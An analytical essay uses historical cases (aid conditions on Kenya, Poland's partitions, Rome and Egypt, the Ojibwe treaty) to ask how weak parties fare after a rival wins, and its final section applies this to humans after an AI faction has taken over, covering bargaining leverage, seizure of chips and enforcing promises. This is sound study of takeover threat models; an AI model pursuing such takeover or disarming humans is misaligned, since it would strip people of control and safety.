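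After the Cold War, aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell from about $18 billion in 1990 to about $13 billion in 2000, before adjusting for inflation, and donors could enforce their conditions. In November 1991 they withheld about $350 million of new aid from Kenya, and within two weeks President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise opposition parties. Dunning (2004) argues in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* that such threats had little effect during the Cold War because donors did not want to lose an ally. The paper studies African countries from 1975 to 1997 and finds that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only after the Cold War ended. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) gives more weight to closer monitoring by donors, which left rulers with less money to buy support.

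Kenya's government lost leverage, which helped its opponents. A weak country's rulers and its people can therefore fare quite differently when a rivalry ends. The donors' power had limits, however, since Moi won the next two elections.

Governments that the winner still needed kept more of their leverage. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, finds that aid generally made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War. After the Cold War, autocrats of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change. Egypt, for example, kept receiving $1.3 billion a year in American military aid.

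North Korea had little that the United States wanted, but it could make plutonium. In 1994 the United States promised it 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two nuclear reactors if it froze its weapons programme. The agreement broke down before the reactors were finished. The government's ability to threaten other countries had kept it in power, but had not protected its people from a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of them before the agreement collapsed.

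### When rivalry destroys the weak

Poland disappeared while its neighbours were still rivals. By 1772 Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and Frederick II of Prussia proposed that all three powers take Polish land instead of fighting over Ottoman land. Poland lost about 30 per cent of its territory and a third of its people.

The Poles then tried to use the rivalry. In 1790 they made an alliance with Prussia, which promised to help if another power attacked, and in 1791 they adopted a constitution that strengthened their government. Russia invaded in 1792. Prussia refused to help, then joined Russia in a second partition the next year. In 1795, after a Polish uprising failed, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left. Poland became independent again only in 1918, when all three empires had collapsed.

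The neighbours wanted Polish land more than they wanted Polish support, and they could avoid a war with one another by dividing it. A weak state's reforms can also bring forward an attack if its neighbours expect it to become harder to conquer.

Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die, which suggests that Poland was not an isolated case. But Fazal compared buffer states with other states, not the same state before and after one rival wins. The finding therefore shows that lying between rivals is dangerous, but it does not show that the survivors would be safer under a single victor.

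### When the weak do well under a hegemon

Rome's victory over Perseus of Macedon saved Egypt. In 168 BC the Seleucid king Antiochus IV was advancing on Alexandria when a Roman envoy handed him an order to withdraw, drew a circle around him, and demanded an answer before he stepped out of it. Antiochus obeyed, which he might not have done while Rome was still fighting Macedon. But Rome was protecting its own interests. A few years later it backed one Egyptian king's claim to Cyprus against his brother, partly because it wanted Egypt divided.

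Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gained more lasting benefits from the Soviet collapse. They recovered their independence in 1991, and in 2004 they joined both NATO and the European Union, which gave them military guarantees, a large market and a vote on the rules.

A weak party can also survive because the stronger one has little reason to take what it has. When Piedmont absorbed the rest of Italy, it left tiny San Marino independent. San Marino had little worth taking, and it had once sheltered Giuseppe Garibaldi, the most popular general of Italian unification.

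Law can also protect the weak, though sometimes very late. In an 1837 treaty, several Ojibwe bands ceded land in present-day Minnesota and Wisconsin but kept the right to hunt and fish on it. Minnesota long ignored that right, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1999 by five votes to four. The victor's own courts enforced the treaty when no foreign power could have.

### What decided the outcomes

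| Weak party | Did the winner still need it? | Could it enforce earlier promises? | Could it still resist? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes nations, 1763 | Somewhat, for furs | No | Yes | Regained gifts and won a boundary |
| Great Lakes nations, after 1815 | Hardly | Not for generations | Very little | Lost most of their land |
| Rhodes, 168 BC | Hardly | No | Not against Rome | Lost territory and trade |
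| Pergamon, 168 BC | Less than before | No | Somewhat | Lost influence but kept its kingdom |
| Kenya's government, 1991 | Hardly | No | No | Accepted opposition parties |
| Egypt's government, after 1991 | Yes | Partly | Somewhat | Kept its military aid |
| North Korea's government, 1994 | No | No | Yes | Obtained a promise of fuel and reactors |

These cases are too few and too varied to show how often each outcome occurs. Kenya, for instance, risked losing money but not territory, partly because conquest had become much rarer since 1945. Still, the most dependable protection for a weak state was being useful to the winner, and it lasted only as long as the winner had no substitute. Promises gave little protection unless someone strong enough to enforce them wanted to do so.

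When the weaker side could resist, the winner might lose less by settling than by fighting, as in 1763, but it also had a reason to disarm the weaker side. In the 160s BC, Rome sent commissioners to Syria to burn its warships and cripple its war elephants, although the two states were at peace.

### Humans after one AI faction has won

A faction that won by conquest might be damaged by the war and need people to repair power stations and run chip factories until it had enough robots. Suppose a strike would deprive it of 10 units of resources in each of the next three years and nothing after that. The threat to strike would be worth up to 30 units at first, 10 by the third year and then nothing. Humans could demand resources early, but the winner could take them back once it no longer needed human workers. Humans would do better to ask for something that would remain hard to take back, such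 as control of hardware that the winner's copies could not enter.

Factions that merged would avoid the damage of a war and have both sides' robots, so they would probably need human help for less time. But a merger might preserve a faction's sincere promise to protect humans, because the faction could insist on writing it into the new AI's goals. If the faction were conquered, its promise would end with it, as the French arrangements with the Great Lakes nations did. So humans would have reason to seek the same promise from every faction, and to ask each to make it a condition of any merger.

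The winner might also leave humans alone because doing so would take few of its resources. If it held 10,000 units of resources and humans needed 6, sparing them would take 0.06 per cent of what it had. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that, and one that did not care might still find it easier to gather energy in space than to fight over the Earth's.

The second possibility becomes less reassuring as the winner grows stronger. An AI that valued every unit equally and gave humans no weight would leave them their 6 units only while it would lose more than 6 by taking them. If that loss was 8 when the AI won and fell by a tenth each year, it would drop below 6 in the third year. Goldstein compares the extreme case, in which the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting, to people stepping on ant-hills. An AI could do great harm without being hostile, just as people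 who clear a forest for farmland are seldom hostile to the animals that live there.

Unlike most harmless neighbours, humans could build another AI, so even a winner that was otherwise indifferent to them would have reason to seize their advanced chips and watch their laboratories. Humans might survive this, but they would have lost their best means of resistance.

A state might keep its promises to protect its reputation. Rome's treatment of Eumenes, for example, made him more popular among the Greeks, whose goodwill was still of some use to Rome. A singleton would have no other powers to impress, although it might behave better if it suspected a hidden rival was watching.

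Clear boundaries could help if the winner wanted to respect them. Goldstein argues that enemies often limit wars by observing obvious lines, such as a coast, and suggests giving AI systems physical territory so that they and humans would share more such lines. The settlement line of 1763 was also easy to recognise, but colonists crossed it because Britain would not pay for enough soldiers to stop them.

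Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein estimate that a single winner is about as likely to be safe for humans as it is to be aligned. This seems too pessimistic if the winner still needs people or can be hurt by them. Otherwise it is about right, provided that "aligned" includes an AI that shares few human values but reliably keeps its word.

The Ojibwe could enforce their treaty because the United States had judges willing to rule against one of its own states, and officials who obeyed them. A faction made up of copies with identical goals might have no such judges or officials. Humans could ask for an independent AI with enough hardware of its own to punish a breach of the agreement. But an AI that powerful would be a rival faction, so the winner would have to accept less than complete victory.
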